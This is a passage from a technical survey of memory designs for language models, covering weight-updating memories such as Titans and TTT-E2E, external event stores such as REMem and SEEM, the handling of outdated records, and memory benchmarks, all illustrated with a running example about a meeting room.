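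The software saves snapshots one after another, so they keep a record of order. If the three meeting-room messages fall in different segments, the first snapshot contains room 12 and not room 30. However, the read cannot easily use this order. All three segments are about the meeting room, so they get similar weights and the model receives a blend. Behrouz and colleagues considered weighting snapshots by their place in the sequence, which could have picked out the first one, but rejected this because it ignores what the segments contain. In their tests, matching on content raised the retrieval score from 33.0 to 40.5. None of those tests measured whether the model could tell which of two things came first.

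## Memory written into weights while the model runs

Titans, one of the recurrent models that Memory Caching extends, stores its memory in the weights of a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. Other designs also write to weights during use, but they differ in which weights change and how.

- **Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on new text. It takes many gradient steps and can alter any of the model's weights, including those that hold its general knowledge. Repeated fine-tuning risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model gets much worse at old tasks as it learns new ones.
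- **Test-time training** takes gradient steps on the text the model is reading, but usually changes only weights set aside for the purpose. Developers train the rest of the model in advance so that these steps will be useful.
- **One-pass writing** takes no gradient steps during use. A separate network reads the text and outputs a small change to the model's weights.

The boundaries of this category are loose. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), an ordinary language model first picks out the relevant spans of a long input and is then trained on them before it answers. The choice of spans matters a great deal. But the model can only pick relevant spans once it has the question, so the method doesn't help an assistant decide in advance what to keep for later questions.

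### Titans: training a memory to predict values from keys

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, start from the same keys, values and queries as Infini-attention. Instead of adding key-value products to a matrix, Titans trains a small network *M* to output the value *v* of a token *x* when it receives the token's key *k*, with a squared-error loss:

$$\ell(M;x_t)=\lVert M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

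The gradient of this loss shows how to change the weights of *M* to improve the prediction. It is large when the stored value is far from the new one, so Behrouz and colleagues call it the token's *surprise*, after the finding that people remember events that violate their expectations. EM-LLM uses surprise to decide where one event ends. Titans uses it to decide how strongly to write:

$$g_t=\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t),\qquad U_t=\eta_t\,U_{t-1}-\theta_t\,g_t,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}+U_t$$

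Here *g* is the surprise and *U* is the update. The network computes three numbers from each token, and each controls one part of the process:

- **θ** is the step size, which sets how much the current token's surprise counts.
- **η** controls momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over. Without it, the gradient can shrink soon after a surprising moment, and the memory may miss what comes next. When the subject changes, η can fall towards 0.
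- **α** is the forgetting gate. At 0 the memory keeps everything it had, and at 1 it discards all of it.

The software reads from memory by running *M* on the query, without changing any weights. Only the memory learns during use, while everything else, including the matrices that produce keys and values, stays fixed after training. For speed, the software processes tokens in chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk using the memory's weights from the start of that chunk.

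Behrouz and colleagues combine the memory with attention in three ways. In *memory as a context*, the model splits the text into segments and uses each segment's tokens to query the memory. It places the results before the segment, along with a few learned vectors that stay fixed during use. Attention processes this combined sequence, and its output updates the memory, so attention helps determine what the memory stores. In *memory as a gate*, the memory and a sliding-window attention layer run in parallel, and a gate mixes their outputs. In *memory as a layer*, the memory processes the text first, and attention processes the result.

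### Two rooms under one key

A memory of a single number shows how these writes interfere. Suppose the memory starts at 0, every message about the meeting has the same key, and the loss is the squared difference between the memory *M* and the room number *v*. The gradient is 2(*M* − *v*), so a step size of 0.25 moves the memory halfway to the new value:

$$M\leftarrow M-0.25\cdot 2(M-v)=M+0.5\,(v-M)$$

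Ana's message about room 12 moves the memory from 0 to 6. Ben's message about room 30 then moves it to 18, a room nobody mentioned.

If Ben had spoken first, the memory would have ended at 13.5 instead of 18, so the result depends on the order of the messages, unlike Infini-attention's plain sum. But no one can recover the messages from 18, because a single message about room 36 would have left the same number.

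Changing the settings changes the error. With momentum of 0.5, half of Ana's step carries over into Ben's, and the memory ends at 21. With a forgetting gate of 0.5 on Ben's message instead, it ends at 15. A step size of 0.5 would copy each new value exactly but lose the old one, as the delta rule does at full strength.

### What richer keys and larger memories change

Interference depends on how much the keys overlap. If the memory holds two numbers, and Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), each message changes only its own number. Repeated steps would bring the two numbers arbitrarily close to 12 and 30. If Ben's key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, his message also changes the number that Ana's key reads. After one step on each message, Ana's key returns 13.9, up from 6 before Ben's message.

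Real keys have hundreds of numbers, and earlier layers can mix a speaker's name or a day into them. Ana's and Ben's messages could then have quite different keys, and a question that mentions Ana might retrieve her message. The question "which room?" alone would still fall somewhere between the two keys.

A larger memory has more room for separate values. A network with at least two layers also avoids a limitation of matrices, whose output for a new key must be a fixed combination of their outputs for the old ones. When Behrouz and colleagues replaced the deep memory in Titans with a matrix, its long-context accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.3%. Removing the forgetting gate instead lowered it to 85.6%. However, deeper memories train more slowly.

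*Double-Take* (2026) notes, however, that recall in these memories doesn't automatically grow with context, and treats capacity, the binding of keys to values, and selectivity as separate requirements. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the task as binding new evidence "without catastrophic interference", which transformers avoid by letting their cache grow. At best, recall declines gradually, as it did when the *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (2026) had to find a hidden item in texts that exceeded the training length. Accuracy collapsed in recurrent transformers that drop their oldest memories first.

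### How much Titans recalls

Behrouz and colleagues trained models of 170 to 760 million weights on texts of 4,000 tokens, then hid an item in texts of up to 16,000. The scores at 16,000 tokens, in percent, were:

| Model | Passkey | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TTT (an earlier test-time training layer) | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory without attention | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
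| Titans, memory as a context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

This is a large improvement over other fixed-size memories, but the table doesn't include a transformer with full attention. The later Memory Caching experiments included one, and Titans scored about half as high as the transformer at the same length.

Titans beat much larger models, including GPT-4, on BABILong, which requires reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. Behrouz and colleagues state that the design scales to contexts longer than two million tokens.

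Independent evidence is limited and less favourable. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model because its makers had released no code and had not specified details such as the number of attention heads. On a task of filling in masked words, adding the memory raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.5%, while an ordinary transformer reached 5.6%. The gain only made up for what the model lost by splitting text into chunks.

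Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text. Accuracy changed in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the data, then slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen matrices that produce keys and values no longer suited the changing memory. Their sequences had at most 512 tokens and their models were weak, so the study provides little evidence about long texts, but it casts doubt on whether the memory can keep learning usefully by itself.

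*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test closer to episodic memory. A small Titans model trained on 10 to 50 facts until it had memorised all of them, yet it completed only 0% to 40% of them correctly in free form. With multiple-choice questions it scored 45% to 85%. The paper attributes the gap to interference during retrieval. It also proposes a rival store. The model's vectors had only 128 numbers, so a larger memory might do better. Still, the result shows that a weight memory may reach a low training loss on a fact and fail to produce it on demand.

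### TTT-E2E: learning to predict the next token

Titans trains its memory to match values to keys inside a layer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduces TTT-E2E, which instead uses next-token prediction, the standard training objective for language models.

A transformer with no attention layers predicts each token from only the one before it. If it takes a gradient step after every token to reduce its error in predicting that token, its weights accumulate information about earlier text and become a memory.

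This works poorly if the model starts from ordinary training, which prepares weights to predict well as they stand and takes no account of the steps to come. Tandon and colleagues therefore train the starting weights *W₀* on the loss the model has *while it is updating itself*:

$$\mathcal L(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1}),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Training the starting weights *W₀* requires differentiating through the update steps, which means taking gradients of gradients. In the small example, ordinary starting weights did barely better than no memory, while weights trained this way came close to full attention.

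The full-scale model adds back attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens and takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens. These steps change only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training.

With three billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as texts grew longer. Performance also depended on the size of the memory. In a smaller model with 24 layers, updating six layers was enough to keep pace with full attention, but updating one or three was not.

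Only part of this advantage comes from memory. TTT-E2E already predicts better in the first 1,000 tokens, before it has updated its weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights need to suit only the present text. Near the end of a long text, where memory should help most, the difference from full attention is small.

The scores below show how often each model found a passkey in tests of exact recall. The last row gives the share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window.

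| | 16K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Window of 8K, no updates | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TTT-E2E | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Share of text in window | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The match between the last two rows suggests that TTT-E2E found the passkey only when it was still inside the attention window, and that the updated weights contributed nothing. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant. It is also a clear case of "objective mismatch", which Zhoubian and colleagues list among the risks of writing memory by optimisation. A passkey in unrelated text does almost nothing to help predict the next sentence, so minimising the loss does little to store it in the weights. A room number in an office conversation might be lost for the same reason.

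TTT-E2E also trains on its own output. After generating 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on them, as it would on a user's text. The guess of room 45 would enter the weights the same way as the messages from Ana and Ben.

### Nested Learning: parts that change at different speeds

Most of these memories last only as long as the text. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "training" because nothing carries over once the memory is cleared. An engineer could save the updated weights, but every conversation would need its own copy. In the TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, 88 million change, so each copy would take up 176 MB at two bytes per weight.

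*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a gap between the speeds at which parts of a transformer update. Attention takes in every new token but loses it at the end of the context, while the feed-forward layers never change after training, and nothing connects the two. The paper's Continuum Memory System replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of layers, each of which adds up its gradients and updates on its own schedule. If three layers update every 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, a text of 64,000 tokens changes the first 64 times, the second eight times and the third once.

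The fast layers adapt quickly and soon overwrite what they have stored. The slower layers change rarely, so they may still hold what a fast layer has just lost. The layers' starting weights are trained together, which gives the fast layers a way to recover that information. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this makes important knowledge hard to forget. Their model, Hope, combines this chain of layers with a version of Titans that also updates the parts that produce its keys, values and learning rates.

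To test this, they converted Llama 3 models with three and eight billion weights to Hope and taught them new categories of text in stages. On all three datasets, Hope was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods and than the same models given examples in their context window. These results are good evidence about learning categories, which are semantic rather than episodic knowledge. In the meeting-room example, a slow layer might still hold room 12 after a fast layer has changed to room 30, but the output passes through the whole chain, and nothing labels one layer's contents as older.

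### A weight update in one pass, with a buffer of exact text

In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (November 2026), Suri and Manocha argue that a fixed-size memory cannot keep every exact date, name and figure. Their system, CLAM, therefore stores those details as text and uses weights for patterns across many conversations.

1. **Read.** After each session, the frozen language model processes the conversation. A second network, the hypernetwork, compresses the model's internal vectors into a fixed set of slots.
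2. **Carry.** A learned gate between 0 and 1 decides, for each slot, how much of the old content to replace. Some slots can hold stable facts while others follow new evidence.
3. **Decode.** The hypernetwork turns the slots into an adapter, a small change to the weights of every layer. For the model with four billion weights, the adapter takes about 7 MB, as much as the key-value cache of some 54 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.
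4. **Look up.** When a question arrives, the software also fetches the five most similar passages from the stored conversations, sorts them by date and puts them in the context window.

Suri and Manocha trained the hypernetwork on about 900,000 synthetic histories. A teacher model answered questions with access to the full history, and the adapted model was trained to give the same answers without it.

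They tested three open models on two sets of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models, in percent:

| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 21.9–23.8 | 15.0–15.6 |
| Text buffer alone | 40.6–47.7 | 35.3–46.8 |
| Both | 47.7–55.3 | 39.3–53.2 |

Most of the performance comes from the retrieved text, but on LoCoMo the adapter adds another 7 to 11 points, and more when the search misses the passage with the answer. When the right passages are always supplied, it adds about 5 points for two models and nothing for the third. Its benefit on LongMemEval-S is less certain, since the margin of error includes zero for two of the three models.

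Ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains every weight on the conversation, scored 33% to 39% on a subset of LoCoMo, well above the adapter alone. On LongMemEval-S, whose histories are about 4.5 times as long, it scored 5% to 8%, while the adapter stayed at about 15%.

One category of questions covers facts that changed during the conversations, like the move from room 12 to room 30. With the text buffer alone, each model answered 62% of these correctly on LongMemEval-S. Adding the adapter lowered the score to 52% and 55% with two models and raised it to 69% with the third. There were only 29 such questions, so the differences amount to two or three answers each, and they provide no evidence that the adapter reliably keeps track of the latest value. None of the study's twelve baselines gave the model the whole history in its context window, so the results don't show whether CLAM beats rereading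 the history.

### Google's sleep framework

CLAM's adapter stays the same size, so it must eventually lose some of what it has stored. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) instead let the long-term part of the network grow. They compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form new ones. Google Research presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026 in *The sleep framework*.

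The model alternates between being awake and sleeping. While awake, it processes new input, and the fast layers of a Continuum Memory System adapt. During sleep, it receives little or no input and does two things.

The first is **consolidation**. The software switches on unused weights in a slower layer, then trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one could do, a step called Knowledge Seeding. The smaller network writes passages, and the enlarged network sees the start of each one and is rewarded according to how closely its continuation matches the original. New knowledge goes into the newly activated weights, so it needn't overwrite old knowledge. The software also switches off some weights in the faster layer.

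The second is **dreaming**. The model generates practice examples and trains on them, concentrating on what it learned recently. Reinforcement learning steers it towards useful examples. It also combines randomly chosen parts of the network to connect knowledge that would otherwise stay separate.

Behrouz and colleagues report that experiments on absorbing new facts, learning from few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning support both the sleep phase and the growth in weights. Their work is the most direct attempt so far to carry what a model learns in one session into its permanent weights.

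However, it is a poor fit for episodic memory, partly by design. The researchers describe human consolidation as a lossy process that turns particular experiences into general knowledge, and they base their method on it. If the method works as intended, the assistant would know on Friday that the meeting is in room 30, but it might have no memory of Wednesday or Ben. Dreaming adds another risk, because the model trains on text it wrote itself. If a practice example included the guess of room 45, the model would rehearse it alongside what Ana and Ben said, and the weights have no separate place to record which of the three was a guess.

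## Event records kept as text or graphs outside the network

Several research groups have had a language model write notes on events, store them outside the network as text or as a graph, and put some of them into the context window when a question arrives. Unlike weights, these notes can have separate fields for the date and speaker. The model's weights don't change, so the approach also works with commercial models available only through an API.

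### From a message to a record

Suppose the messages in the office conversation are dated, and on Wednesday 4 March 2026 Ben writes "The meeting is in room 30. They moved it yesterday." Most designs of this kind process the message in about seven steps.

1. **Cut.** The software divides the conversation into pieces, such as sessions, single messages or groups of three sentences.
2. **Extract.** A prompt asks a language model to list who did what, when and where.
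3. **Date.** The model replaces "yesterday" with 3 March 2026, which it can do reliably only if the prompt includes the date of the message.
4. **Match.** The software decides whether "it" is the meeting, and whether this is the meeting that Ana mentioned on Monday.
5. **Store.** The record goes into a list, a graph or both.
6. **Retrieve.** When a question arrives, the software searches the records by name, meaning, exact words or date.
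7. **Answer.** A language model reads the retrieved records and replies.

The first five steps usually happen before anyone knows the question. For the office conversation, a full set of records would look like this:

| Speaker | What happened | Date of message | Date of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The meeting is in room 12 | 2 March | not given |
| Ben | The meeting moved to room 30 | 4 March | 3 March |
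| The assistant | Guessed that the meeting is in room 45 | 5 March | not given |

The two date columns can differ. If someone mentions on Friday that the meeting was in room 8 in February, a store that keeps only message dates will list room 8 as the latest location. These records would be enough to answer all three questions about the meeting, but each design keeps a different part of them.

### Generative Semantic Workspace: actors whose roles change

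Rajesh, Holur and colleagues designed the Generative Semantic Workspace (*Beyond Fact Retrieval*, 2025) for stories in which people move about and change roles. In one synthetic chapter, an unnamed man enters the Metropolitan Museum of Art, sees on a clock that it is 22 September 2026, and later hears Carter Stewart give a talk on statistics. To work out where and when Stewart spoke, a system has to combine three paragraphs, two of which don't mention him.

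The software first replaces pronouns with names throughout the chapter, then cuts the text into pieces of three sentences. The Operator, a set of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists the *actors* in each piece, which include people, places, dates and objects. It records each actor's *roles*, such as presenter or suspect, and *states*, such as free or captured. It also records questions that the text leaves open, such as when a trial will take place. Another prompt links actors that share a time or place, even if the piece doesn't specify the time or place.

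The Reconciler then merges each piece into the workspace. It matches actors, answers open questions and fills in missing times and places. When one actor's time or place changes, the software updates every actor linked to that one, so Stewart's record can gain the museum and the date. Older roles, states and places stay in the record with their own timestamps. Without the links for time and place, the system found 83% of the correct items, down from 89%.

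Rajesh and colleagues describe the update with a probability formula. If *C_n* is the *n*th piece of text, *W_n* the Operator's reading of it and *M_n* the workspace afterwards, then

$$P(M_n\mid C_{0:n})=\sum_{M_{n-1},\,W_n}P(M_n\mid M_{n-1},W_n)\,P(M_{n-1}\mid C_{0:n-1})\,P(W_n\mid C_n)$$

The sum covers every possible earlier workspace and every possible reading, each weighted by its probability. The working system doesn't calculate this sum. GPT-4o gives one output at each step, at its most repeatable setting, and the workspace keeps that output. If the Operator were only 60% sure that the meeting moved on 3 March, the workspace would still store 3 March, without the uncertainty.

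As built, the Reconciler also works only within a chapter. If each day in the office were a chapter, the store would hold three workspaces, each recording one room for the meeting. For a question about the meeting, the software would find the meeting's name in all three by simple string matching, rank the summaries by similarity to the question and pass them to GPT-4o. GPT-4o would then have to use the dates to identify the change of room.

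Building the workspaces for a book of 200 chapters, about 103,000 tokens, cost about $15. The notes for each question then cost about 0.9 cents, compared with 25 cents for rereading the whole book, so the savings cover the building cost after about 62 questions. Compared with ordinary RAG, which costs about 2.2 cents a question, covering it would take more than 1,100 questions.

### REMem: dated sentences and time-limited facts

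Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, keep two kinds of record in one graph. A *gist* is a dated sentence about one event. A *fact* has a subject, a predicate and an object, and may have a point in time, a start or an end. Ben's message might produce:

- **Gist:** [4 March 2026] Ben said that the meeting moved to room 30 on 3 March 2026.
- **Fact:** (meeting, is in, room 30), starting 3 March 2026.

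Each gist, subject and object becomes a node in the graph. The software links the subject and object of every fact, and links each gist to all the subjects and objects from the same piece of text. It also links any two gists whose vectors have a similarity of at least 0.8. The three messages about the meeting would probably meet that threshold, so a search that found one could lead to the others.

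REMem keeps contradictory facts when it writes, so the facts about rooms 12, 30 and 45 all stay. The answering model chooses between them and can call search tools for several rounds. The tools search by meaning or by exact words, filter by date, sort and count. To find out which room came first, the model could retrieve every fact about the meeting in date order and take the first, which gives the right answer if the dates are correct.

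REMem records the source less reliably. The fact above doesn't mention Ben, so only the gist shows who spoke. The graph can't identify the speaker either, because if all three messages came from one session, the software would join every gist to every room. In Shu and colleagues' own tests on questions about long conversations, removing the gists lowered REMem's score from 76 to 49 out of 100, while removing the facts lowered it by only two points.

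### SEEM: frames that point back to the text

*Structured Episodic Event Memory* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SEEM, a system that puts a layer of event frames above a graph of dated facts. A frame has a summary and one or more events, each with slots for participants, action, time, location, reason and method. For Ben's message, the action would be "the meeting moved to room 30", the time would be 3 March, and the reason would be blank.

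The frames and the facts both point back to the original passages. When the software creates a frame, it finds the most similar older frame and prompts a model to judge whether they describe the same event. If they do, the software uses another prompt to merge them, and the merged frame keeps the pointers of both. The prompt instructs the model to merge only exact matches and to keep a plan separate from its execution. In one long conversation, 629 passages became 478 frames, of which 371 each came from a single passage and one came from eight.

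The pointers also help with the search. The software extracts facts from the question, finds similar ones in the graph and follows the graph's links to the five most relevant passages. It then looks up the frames those passages belong to and adds the other passages the frames point to, up to ten in total. If Ana's and Ben's messages shared a frame, finding one would bring in the other.

The extraction prompt includes an instruction not to record the act of speaking as a separate event, which is a risk for source memory. A model that followed it strictly could turn Ana's message into an event in which a meeting is in room 12, with no record that she said so. The sample frame that Lu and colleagues print breaks this rule, since its two events are a question from Joanna and a reply from Nate. In either case, the source can be recovered because the pointer leads to the original passage, which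 shows who was speaking.

### ARTEM: a network that forms its own categories

ARTEM stores events by time and place in a self-organising network, which creates its own categories as input arrives. It builds on adaptive resonance theory, an older family of neural networks. As *Lifelong Learning of Spatiotemporal Representations with Dual-Memory Recurrent Self-Organization* (2018) explains, these networks compare each input with stored templates and can add a new unit when nothing is similar enough. A setting called vigilance controls how fine the distinctions are. At low vigilance, the three office messages could all fall under one template for messages about the meeting room, while at high vigilance each would get its own.

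An earlier network of this type, EM-ART, shows how such a memory can keep order without dates. According to *A Stabilized Feedback Episodic Memory (SF-EM) and Home Service Provision Framework* (2019), each kind of event has a node. When an event occurs, its node goes to 1 and every other node shrinks by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is one half, the office messages give:

- after Ana: (1, 0, 0)
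- after Ben: (0.5, 1, 0)
- after the guess: (0.25, 0.5, 1)

Another layer stores the final pattern as an episode. Smaller numbers mean earlier events. But if Ana repeated her message on Friday, her node would return to 1 and the pattern would become (1, 0.25, 0.5), losing the record of Monday. The 2019 paper describes a later network, Deep ART, with extra channels that distinguish repeated events. EM-ART also gives each memory a strength that decays, and deletes the memory when its strength falls below a threshold.

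### E-mem: extraction after the question

In *E-mem*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to preprocessing conversations into vectors or graphs, arguing that it cuts events off from their context. E-mem keeps the full text in overlapping segments. For example, 1,000-token segments that start every 800 tokens overlap by 200 tokens. A small language model, the assistant, handles each segment, and the software also stores a short summary of it.

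When a question arrives, the software searches the summaries, the vectors of the full segments and the exact words of the text. It activates the assistant for each segment that any of these searches finds. Each assistant reads its whole segment and returns the relevant evidence with an absolute date. A larger master model combines the evidence and can ask follow-up questions.

In E-mem, a model works out what "yesterday" means only when someone asks a question, using that question and the surrounding conversation. A mistake affects that answer but not the stored text. The drawback is that several models must read whole segments for each question.

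If pieces of evidence conflict, the master model gives priority to the most recent. In the office, the most recent would be room 45, which was the assistant's own guess. The text shows who was speaking, so a helper could report that room 45 was a guess, but the rule about dates doesn't require it to.

| Design | What it stores | Does the answering stage see the original text? | What happens to conflicting records |
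|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Semantic Workspace | dated roles, states and places for each actor | no | keeps the older ones with their dates |
| REMem | dated sentences and time-limited facts | no | keeps them all |
| SEEM | event frames and dated facts, with pointers | yes, for passages the search finds | may merge frames, but keeps both pointers |
| E-mem | full text and short summaries | yes, through the assistants | prefers the latest when answering |

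### Errors at writing

In the first two designs, the answering model receives only the output of an earlier prompt. Suppose the software processes Ben's message on Friday without including the date he sent it in the extraction prompt. The extracting model might take "yesterday" to mean Thursday 5 March and store that date. The record would then not contain the word "yesterday", so the answering model would give the wrong day even if it read the record perfectly.

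Merging names can do similar damage. SEEM merges nodes in its graph when their vectors are similar enough, so it could merge "room 12" with "room 30". REMem links similar gists without merging them, so a mistaken link leaves both sentences intact. The Generative Semantic Workspace can spread a mistake, because it passes a new time or place to every linked actor. If the Operator wrongly linked Ana's announcement to the same time as Ben's, correcting the time of one would also change the other's time.

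Real systems make errors like these. Shu and colleagues tested Mem0, an open-source memory system for assistants, on encyclopedia passages. From a passage about Ferdinand Daučík, it extracted a sentence that listed the Spanish football clubs he had managed but omitted his name. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that rewrote a memory without new evidence. The new version presented an earlier piece of work as complete, although nothing in the old version supported this.

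Lu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in extraction or merging can permanently corrupt SEEM's records. Their sample frame has a small error. It records that Nate has owned "them" since about January 2019 without identifying what he owns, although the prompt instructs the model to resolve pronouns. SEEM can sometimes recover from such errors because its answering prompt instructs the model to trust the original passages over the frames and facts. But this works only if the search, which starts from the extracted facts, finds the right passage.

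Many failures also occur at the reading stage. Shu and colleagues examined 100 of REMem's wrong answers about conversations. In 18, the model replied that it had no information although the search had found the evidence. In another 46, it picked the wrong value or misunderstood what a record referred to. Errors with dates and numbers accounted for 19. In one of these, REMem placed a party on 18–19 June when the right answer was the weekend after 3 June, a mistake that could have arisen at either stage.

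### Outdated records can be worse than none

Even a record that was correct when the model wrote it can become wrong. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks, which were split into four phases of 40 and run with 50 random seeds. In the reversal phase, the tool that had worked for a given type of task stopped working. Nothing in the task showed this, so the agent had to discover the change by failing.

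| Memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only: keeps every record in use | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins: a new success replaces the old record | 0.210 |
| Clears the memory after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA: retires records that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 |

The append-only memory kept returning records that recommended the old tool, and the agent kept using it. Without a memory, the agent did not see these records and chose well more often. In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, the memory does more harm than good when ξη exceeds the benefit of the records that are still correct, where ξ is the probability that the search returns an outdated record and η is the probability that the agent follows it.

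More surprisingly, last-write-wins did no better, because it recorded only successes. After the reversal, the agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it had no new success to replace the old record.

TEPA also learns from failures. For each record it counts the supporting observations *s* and the conflicting ones *f*, and estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

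It retires a record when *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures, more than the whole phase contains. A second rule retires a record when its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. If "recent" means the last three, two failures are enough. A score of 0.950 corresponds to two failures in 40 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues report that the errors were concentrated just after the reversal. Retired records go to an archive and remain available for checking.

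This test shows one way a memory can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real assistants. It used a fixed program in place of a language model and gave the memory exact labels for each type of task. A second version with real files gave almost the same scores (0.203 for append-only, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA), but it used the same schedule and update rules, so it adds little evidence.

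Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels, a rare measurement of how errors made when writing to memory affect performance. TEPA's success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.908 with 5% of labels wrong, and to 0.777 with 20% wrong.

The office example is closer to another of their tests, in which new statements replaced old ones and a language model answered questions from the memory. The append-only memory scored 0.583, while last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890. Last-write-wins works here because the agent is told the new fact and doesn't have to discover it. The researchers report no score without memory for this test, so it can't show whether outdated statements are worse than no memory. Retiring records stopped helping on a much longer history of about 262,000 tokens. TEPA scored 0 there and append-only scored 0.350, though on at most 100 questions.

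In a separate experiment, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, without any memory, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 19 of 100 questions about changing facts. It answered 97 correctly when it received a single correct statement. The two conditions used different prompts and all the questions came from one history, but the gap suggests that a model can use the current fact once something has selected it.

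### Choosing which record to replace

In the office example, last-write-wins would keep only room 45, like the delta rule at full strength. TEPA's archive would preserve the earlier rooms, but its default settings suit repeated trials better than single announcements, because it proposes a new record only after three supporting observations and Ben announced room 30 once.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) proposes a rule that fits the office better. A reliable correction from a user may change a memory, but a rumour or a statement invented by an assistant should not. Under that rule, Ben's message replaces Ana's, and the guess is ignored. The software can apply the rule only if the record shows who spoke. REMem's facts, for example, do not show this.

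Another option is to reread the current documents instead of using a stored record. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compared the two approaches on summaries of patients' medical problems. Rereading scored at least as well as stored memory in every comparison. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the number of statistically significant differences ranged from none to all twelve, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the wording.

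## How much is recalled: separate stores against long context windows

A separate memory store is worth building if it helps a model answer better than rereading the original text would, or equally well with fewer resources. Many papers on memory systems omit this comparison or use a different model for each method.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

When one memory system answers 70% of questions correctly and another answers 60%, the gap may come from a better store, a stronger answering model, or more text in the context window. A system that puts 9,000 tokens in the window is more likely to include the right passage than one that puts in 900. A fair comparison therefore uses the same answering model and the same number of tokens for every store. It also needs a full-context baseline, in which the same model receives the whole text, to show whether a store improves accuracy over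 reading everything or only reduces it less than other stores do.

Adding an "oracle" test, in which the model receives only the passages that contain the answer, shows roughly how much a perfect search could improve results.

Pink (2025) tested EM-LLM on a novel and changed only the memory. Llama 3.1 8B judged the same 296 pairs of passages with the same style of prompt, once with its ordinary attention layers and once with EM-LLM in their place. Few of the comparisons below isolate the effect of memory as well.

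### The Episodic Memory Benchmark

Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025), in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, describe each event by four items: a time, a place, the entities involved (usually a person) and the content, meaning what happened. They built their test books in four steps:

1. They drew up lists of 100 dates, places, people and kinds of event.
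2. They sampled events from these lists, with a skewed distribution that made some items recur in many events and others appear only once.
3. A language model wrote one chapter for each event, following instructions about which paragraph should contain the date, the place and so on. Software and a second set of prompts checked the result.
4. They joined the chapters into a book.

The short book has 20 chapters and about 10,000 tokens, and the long one has 200 chapters and about 103,000 tokens. The stories are invented, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

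Any subset of the four items can serve as a cue. A question might give a place and ask for everyone seen there, or give a person and a place and ask for all the dates. In the office example, the cue "Wednesday" matches one event, while "the meeting" matches three. The long book comes with 686 questions, of which 180 match no event, and the correct response to those is that nothing in the book fits.

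A language model extracts the items from each answer and scores how well each true item was matched, from 0 to 1. Tan, Subagdja and Tan, in *ARTEM*, print the formulas. With *P* for the set of items in the answer, *G* for the true items and *s_j* for the match scores,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{\min(|P|,|G|)},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

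If the true answer is rooms 12, 30 and 45 and the model lists only 12 and 30, precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. If it lists all three and adds an invented room 50, F1 is 1, because the minimum in the first formula ignores the extra item. Huet and colleagues call their score optimistic for this reason, so the questions with no true answer are the main check on invented items.

### Reading, retrieval and fine-tuning on the same book

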